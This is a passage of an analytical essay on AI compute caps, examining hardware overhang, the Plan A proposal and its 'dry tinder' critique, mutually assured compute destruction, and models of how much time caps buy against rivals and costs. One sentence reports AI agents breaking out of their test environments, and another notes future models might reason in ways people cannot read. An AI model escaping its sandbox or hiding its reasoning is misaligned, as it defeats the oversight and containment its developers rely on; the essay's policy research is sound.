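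A longer slowdown also makes the cap harder to enforce, because the overhang grows. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability would then fall almost fourfold a year. A model that cost $100 million at the start would cost less than $7 million two years later, so many more organisations could afford to break the cap. Those already at the limit would also have more to gain by breaking it.

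felipecalerof doesn't think a regulator could easily stop this by restricting chip factories or academic research. Letting the cap rise slowly would help. Another possibility is to keep a slowly rising cap until developers run into physical limits, such as the time signals take to travel between chips, and could not use a much larger allowance anyway. A tax has a built-in release, since companies become willing to pay more as each unit of compute becomes more useful, but for the same reason it gradually stops slowing them down.

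### Plan A and the "dry tinder" problem

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes the largest overhang anyone has deliberately proposed. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They restrict new algorithms but allow the world's stock of chips to grow. They want to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

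Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026. The city has stopped a fire at its gates, but is filling its streets with wood. His figures come from the plan's own authors:

1. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, from 2030. After three years there is about 100 times as much.
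2. It grows at that rate for one more year and then by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which adds another factor of roughly 100 by 2040.
3. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
4. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as it would have in 2030. By 2040 the figure would be 5^4, or about 600.

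An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Many more countries and companies would have enough chips to start one. Plan A also creates a software overhang. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones at once.

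These numbers are very sensitive to the third step. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, now gives a best guess of six, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8:

| Speed-up from ten times more compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

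The right-hand column is much too literal a reading of the estimate. One reader of the *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* post on the forum LessWrong objected that some research has to happen in sequence. If it takes a week to find out whether an idea worked, more chips won't make the week shorter. If such waiting made up only 5% of a year's work, even unlimited compute could make the explosion at most 20 times as fast, so it would last at least 18 days. That would still be alarming, but it would leave governments some time to respond.

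How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan might create the danger it was meant to avoid. Compute caps have a related problem, because the more the speed of AI research depends on compute, the more a cap slows it, and the more dangerous a large stock of chips becomes if the rules collapse.

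### Destroying the chips

Plan A anticipates this problem and proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement breaks down, each side destroys the data centres that the other has built since the agreement began. American data centres would go in a country such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, so that the rival could reach them without bombing either country's home territory. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival to keep working. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as a version of an earlier proposal under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. He also quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host the data centres, though thezvi doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the plan.

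In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because they would have more chips. Destroying the additional chips is meant to bring back roughly the situation before the agreement. He wants destruction to be very costly for both sides, so that neither threatens it over a trade dispute.

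Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might also take too long, particularly if the violator had disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend them.

His biggest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would stop a government from punishing a violation, since it would lose its own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hold back. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, they would be left with older chips in storage, of which the United States has 80% and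 China 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as its rival to a tenth as much.

The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could quickly build new ones. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but would require a lot of trust in AI.

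Kokotajlo largely accepts the point about willpower. He told 80,000 Hours that a future American president might decide superintelligence was safe, and that other countries might be worried but not worried enough to wreck their economies. The United States would then go ahead. He thinks this would still be better than today, because the world would have had several slower years to study the risks. That is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a whole, but it doesn't show that the threat would prevent a fast explosion. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a member of the team also accepts that a badly managed pause could leave the world worse off than before, with more chips and less political will, though even a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

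### Which input is safer to let grow?

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. If that agreement collapsed, developers could start buying chips again, but the chips would take time to make and install. Under Plan A there would be no such delay, because the chips would already be there. Overhang, usually an argument against compute caps, is therefore a reason to cap hardware in this case.

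Kokotajlo prefers more compute to better algorithms for several reasons. People can destroy a chip but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to develop dangerous aims than larger versions of familiar ones. Finally, extra compute makes it easier to use safety methods that need more of it. For example, today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check, but future models might reason more efficiently in numbers that nobody can read. If keeping the reasoning readable took ten times as much compute, developers with plenty of chips could still do it, but those with a fixed supply would get only a tenth as much work done.

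Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage and isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting hardware because that is easier to reverse. A government can always allow more chips later, but it will find it very hard to make companies tear down data centres once they have built thousands of them. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, and the AI Futures Project lists it as a promising variant that might also be easier to enforce.

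However, better software would probably leak to secret projects with few chips. Davidson's partial remedies are tighter security, algorithms designed for the particular hardware that legal developers use, and a preference for methods that work only at large scale. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether governments could steer research towards such methods.

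## Does a cap still buy time on balance?

A cap buys time if capability grows more slowly with it than without it, even after developers have put more effort into whatever the cap doesn't restrict. How much time it buys depends mostly on how much of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of *c* each year, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a*. Effective compute then grows by a factor of *c* × *a* each year. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, the speed of progress is proportional to ln *c* + ln *a*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

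Now a government freezes the size of training runs, so that only the algorithms improve. Let m be the pace of algorithmic progress under the cap relative to before. It is above 1 if developers find better methods faster than they used to, and below 1 if the cap slows their research. The share of the old speed that remains is

m ln a / (ln c + ln a)

A reasonable value for c is 5, the yearly growth factor for training compute that Epoch AI thought in 2025 developers could sustain for another year or two. We can set a to 6, twice the usual estimate, to leave room for improvements in post-training. Effective compute then grows 30-fold a year without a cap. With a cap and m = 1, it grows sixfold a year, so progress runs at ln 6 / ln 30, or 53%, of its uncapped speed. If the cap also halves the pace of algorithmic research, progress runs at 26% of its uncapped speed.

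Algorithms would have to deliver the whole 30-fold gain every year to cancel the slowdown, which means an m of about 1.9. The next table repeats the calculation for lower and higher values of a.

| Algorithmic gain per year (a) | Speed left if m = 1 | Speed left if m = 0.5 | m that cancels the slowdown | Delay from a two-year cap if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.19 years |
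| 6 | 53% | 26% | 1.9 | 0.95 years |
| 60 | 72% | 36% | 1.4 | 0.56 years |

In the middle row, developers make 1.05 years of progress in two years, so they end up 0.95 years behind. They stay behind only if they don't use the chips and methods they have built up to catch up afterwards.

The bottom row is the most favorable to the critics' case, but even there the cap cuts speed by more than a quarter, and developers would need a 300-fold gain in efficiency each year to offset it. Estimates as high as 60-fold probably also include gains from distillation, which wouldn't help a leading developer.

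The formula assumes that the old growth rates would have continued, that the cap binds from the first day, and that better algorithms help as much when training runs stay the same size as when they grow. The last assumption favors the critics' case, since some of the most valuable methods of the past decade helped mainly in larger runs.

### How high could m go?

A ceiling on single training runs frees the chips that larger runs would have used. Based on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, that ten times as much compute for experiments yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. On that assumption, raising m to 1.9 would take about five times as much compute for experiments. If final runs use a tenth of R&D compute, moving that tenth to experiments increases the compute for experiments by only 11%, which raises m to about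 1.04.

The effect is larger if final runs were about to take a bigger share of R&D compute. Suppose that, without the cap, compute for final runs would have grown fivefold a year while the developer's total compute grew 2.2-fold, as OpenAI's has. Final runs would have gone from 10% of R&D compute to about half in two years. By then the cap would have roughly doubled the compute available for experiments and raised m to about 1.3. With a = 6, progress would run at 70% of its old speed.

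Extra labour could raise m. In the AI Futures Model, a hundredfold increase in people writing code in parallel about doubles research effort, and AI agents might eventually supply that much labour. But only labour added because of the cap counts towards m, and the agents would supply most of theirs without a cap.

The formula leaves out heavier inference, which is a separate channel. By Ord's rule of thumb, using five times as much inference per question is worth about as much as tripling training compute. A developer that made this increase every year, on top of any it had already planned, would keep about 86% of its old speed at a = 6 and m = 1. To keep all of it, the developer would have to increase inference tenfold each year, or a hundredfold over a two-year cap, and it could afford that for only a few uses.

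A cap also delays capability less if compute growth was going to slow anyway. Epoch AI predicted a slowdown because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before funding the next one. It estimated that longer lead times would postpone the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. If training compute would have grown only 2.2-fold a year, a two-year cap would delay capability by 0.6 years instead of 0.95.

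### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Published models mostly predict a bigger slowdown than the 53% case, because they limit experiments as well as training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two parts:

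1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute.
2. The pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

The second part means that a fixed quantity of experiments yields smaller and smaller gains. Algorithms can keep improving at a constant rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing. If that compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast, and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. If compute stops growing altogether, algorithmic progress eventually slows to almost nothing, so m falls towards zero.

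Adding researchers to the model changes this only a little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, freezing compute would cut that growth by about 90%.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the first part by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should come from compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one slope fitted both families well. But the line flattened somewhat at the high end of compute, and the team doesn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

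The comparison also gives an estimate of 3.5 for a when post-training is included. At that value and m = 1, a cap would leave 44% of the old speed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, which is too wide to show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, AI agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The forecast dates may be too late, since they start from a trend in which the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, and METR has measured faster growth since 2024.

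A larger doubt concerns the assumption that compute, not labour, always limits research. That assumption rules out automated researchers speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Model allows for such a speed-up but limits how much coding labour can achieve without more experiments. In runs with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the date when compute for both training and experiments stops growing varies between runs. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering.

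| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A freeze in 2027 makes the remaining time to the Automated Coder about four times as long. Larger training runs had been supplying about half of all progress, and the freeze removes that half. The other half, algorithmic progress, gradually slows, averaging about half its old pace over the following 12 years, because about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute for experiments. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of its old pace, close to the 26% that the simple formula gives for m = 0.5.

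A freeze in 2029 delays the Automated Coder by only about a year. By then developers have more compute and less progress left to make, and a freeze stops them from adding compute but doesn't reduce what they already have. These runs are rough and rest on one forecaster's parameters, but they show why Anthropic's six-week postponement, which didn't stop experiments or chip purchases, has almost no effect in the same model.

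A ceiling on single runs therefore probably belongs near the m = 1 column of the first table, and a cap on all R&D compute nearer to m = 0.5 or below.

### Early months and late months

The delay also has to come at a useful time. The AI Futures Project modelled its minimum compute shares for customers and published safety research, starting when the Automated Coder arrives. It found that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak.

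Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, supplies equations that show why. Gan, an economist, adopts the project's example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to beating top experts at nearly every cognitive task. Compute doubles every six months, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, and the AI's own help makes research ten times as productive by the end. Developers normally spend half their compute on capabilities research. The proposed shares would cut this to 5%, or effectively 10% once the published safety work is counted. Putting 10% into Gan's equations gives the following times:

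| Part of the capability range | Full speed | With compute shares | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.1 months | 24.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Second half | 2.9 months | 3.7 months | 0.8 months |

By the time a slowed developer reaches the second half, its stock of compute has grown for nine more months, which makes up for much of the smaller share.

The AI Futures Project considers the early months worth less, because the danger is greater near the end and smarter AI can help more with safety. Setting a minimum age for the models that do research has the opposite effect to a cap, with faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

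Gan's own analysis mostly favours buying time early. In his model, a month's pause produces safety knowledge that reduces every danger still ahead, but it also leaves people exposed to the risk from the current AI model for that month. Early pauses save more than later ones because nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current AI model is fairly safe. A 12-month pause that starts with the Automated Coder, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. After about month 16, a further month with only the usual amount of safety research makes catastrophe more likely, because the AI model in use is already dangerous.

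Waiting does better than pausing immediately only if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of what people learned early on also becomes obsolete. The best pause then starts in month 9 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

These percentages come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative guesses, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weak models will still apply to strong ones. It also concerns a fairly short period, since Gan measures time from the Automated Coder. If a cap came years before that, the gap between the weak and strong models would be larger, and the lessons would still have to apply.

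Some of the project's members think aggressive limits today would clearly help, while others expect them to be neutral or slightly good. Their median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. Starting early would let governments practise and set a precedent. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached it until something more dangerous exists.

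### What a leader gives up by slowing alone

If only American developers obey a cap, everyone else can use the delay to catch up. President Trump rejects slowing down for this reason. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

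The AI Futures Project thinks American developers could pause for longer than their current lead before China caught up. It puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if American developers stopped completely, because China relies so heavily on American models and methods.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts this idea into an equation. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, and when it has almost caught up it depends almost entirely on its own research. If u is the ratio of the follower's copied progress to its own progress when the leader stops, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times the original lead. At u = 3.9 this multiplier is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts about a year.

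A u of 3.9 means that 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan derived this value from the one-year estimate, so it can't serve as evidence for that estimate. But anyone who accepts the estimate has to believe that China depends on the leader this heavily.

A cap would slow the leader but not stop it. In the simplest version of Gan's model, where speeds are constant, the follower never overtakes the leader if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With a six-month lead, the leader needs at least 20% of its old speed to meet that condition. If a cap left the leader with 53% of its old speed, its lead would shrink over time from six months' worth of progress at the old speed to about two and a half months' worth. At 26%, it would shrink to about two weeks' worth.

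So a cap that slows the leader effectively uses up much more of its lead, and any unilateral slowdown helps followers narrow the gap. The speed below which the leader would eventually fall behind is also uncertain. If the true lead is eight months and catching up still takes a year, the follower must be doing more of its own research, and this threshold rises to 42% of the leader's old speed. A leader slowed to 26% would then eventually fall behind.

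ChinaTalk reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 after comparing several estimates. It expects limits on compute, or on the use of AI for research, to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of compute causes a shorter delay than it might seem. At the growth rate behind IFP's estimate of China's lag, halving American research compute would cause a delay of about three months. Cutting it twelvefold, from 60% of a company's compute to 5%, would cause a delay of nearly 12 months, almost the whole advantage that IFP attributes to compute. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore fits a moderate cap much better than a severe one.

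If American companies held each model back from public release for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to distil it. ChinaTalk thinks this would probably preserve America's true lead and might widen it, but it wouldn't slow the development of more capable AI inside the companies.

Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* because he considers America's compute more important than its lead in research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much total AI compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good AI. It could then match its rival's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if the two countries' models were equally capable,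 the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

This argument depends on the export controls continuing to work, and on China not pooling its chips in one project while American chips remain divided between competitors. Parrack discusses both objections. The argument also depends on the kind of cap, since a limit on the share of compute used for research lets the country with more chips stay ahead, but a fixed limit in FLOP lets foreign rivals catch up.

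Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would set companies back as much as the models imply. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of their test environments, and steadier development might have avoided some of that loss. Companies could also use the extra time to protect their AI models. Racing to build a model brings little lasting advantage if a foreign government can steal it soon after it is finished. The extra time reduces the risk of theft only if companies actually improve their security.

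A rival is another reason to prefer early delay. In Gan's simulations, a monthly limit on risk and a minimum age for research models make the leader safer but increase the overall danger to the world. Both slow the leader most towards the end, when the follower can catch up using AI that is highly capable and less carefully tested. Compute shares spread the delay out more, so they give the follower less opportunity to catch up this way.

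### If the rival accepts a cap too

When both countries pause, neither falls behind the other, so they can pause for longer. Gan puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for that long. In his example, the leader can't pause alone for more than a year without losing its position, but a joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%.

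That last figure assumes that the first country to complete the transition ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by defending the rest of the world. If each country instead continues until it completes its own transition, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. The delay then achieves almost nothing, because the follower eventually takes the same risks with weaker safety research.

A joint pause also gets harder to maintain if chips keep accumulating. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it restarted after a year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so inspections must become more intensive and expensive. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both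 countries also commit to verified safety research.

His game assumes that each side would rather advance than pause, whatever the other does, unless inspections deter it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, thinks this assumption may be too pessimistic. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country races to superintelligence, 60% if only the rival does, and 10% if neither does. If the rival races, racing lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, so you have a reason to race too. But if the rival doesn't race, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Both countries may therefore be willing to keep a cap if each expects the other to. This depends on both governments believing in the danger, because one that doesn't will race regardless.

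### What the delay costs

Some objections would apply even if a cap slowed everyone equally. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress call slowing AI a drastic step because AI might provide cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They also note that Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, so the evidence that automated research has made progress explosive is still unclear.

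Carlsmith gives a way to weigh such drawbacks. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both these deaths and this risk, each year of delay prolongs them. The delay is still worthwhile if each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a slowdown would easily achieve this.

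As Carlsmith summarises it, a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and supports much shorter delays, a few years at most. The starting level of risk matters less in this calculation than how fast it falls. Even a 99% chance of disaster doesn't justify waiting if waiting barely reduces it. A two-year cap that delays AI by 0.95 years would therefore have to lower the risk by up to about one percentage point to be worthwhile. That is easy to achieve if researchers use the time well, but companies that moved all their spare compute to customers might not achieve it.

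Customers lose out too. Gan compared plans that put all compute into safety research first and then resume development. Among those that keep monthly risk below a fixed limit and delay AI by no more than a year, the plan with the smallest loss stops serving customers for 7.5 months. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five, because services grow so much after development finishes. Gan does not convert lives or risk into the value of services, so his figures can't show whether the reduction in risk is worth the loss.

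Fist and Khan want the government to prepare to slow AI research, but to slow it only once the research passes specified thresholds. Companies would then move resources from the most dangerous research into safety work and wider use of existing AI, which could offset some of the lost benefits. Preparing would also reduce the temptation to pass a crude law in a panic, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. But if the AI Futures Model is right, freezing compute in 2029 instead of 2027 would cut the delay in reaching the Automated Coder from nine years to one. The later freeze would still make the dangerous stage after the Automated Coder about three times as long.
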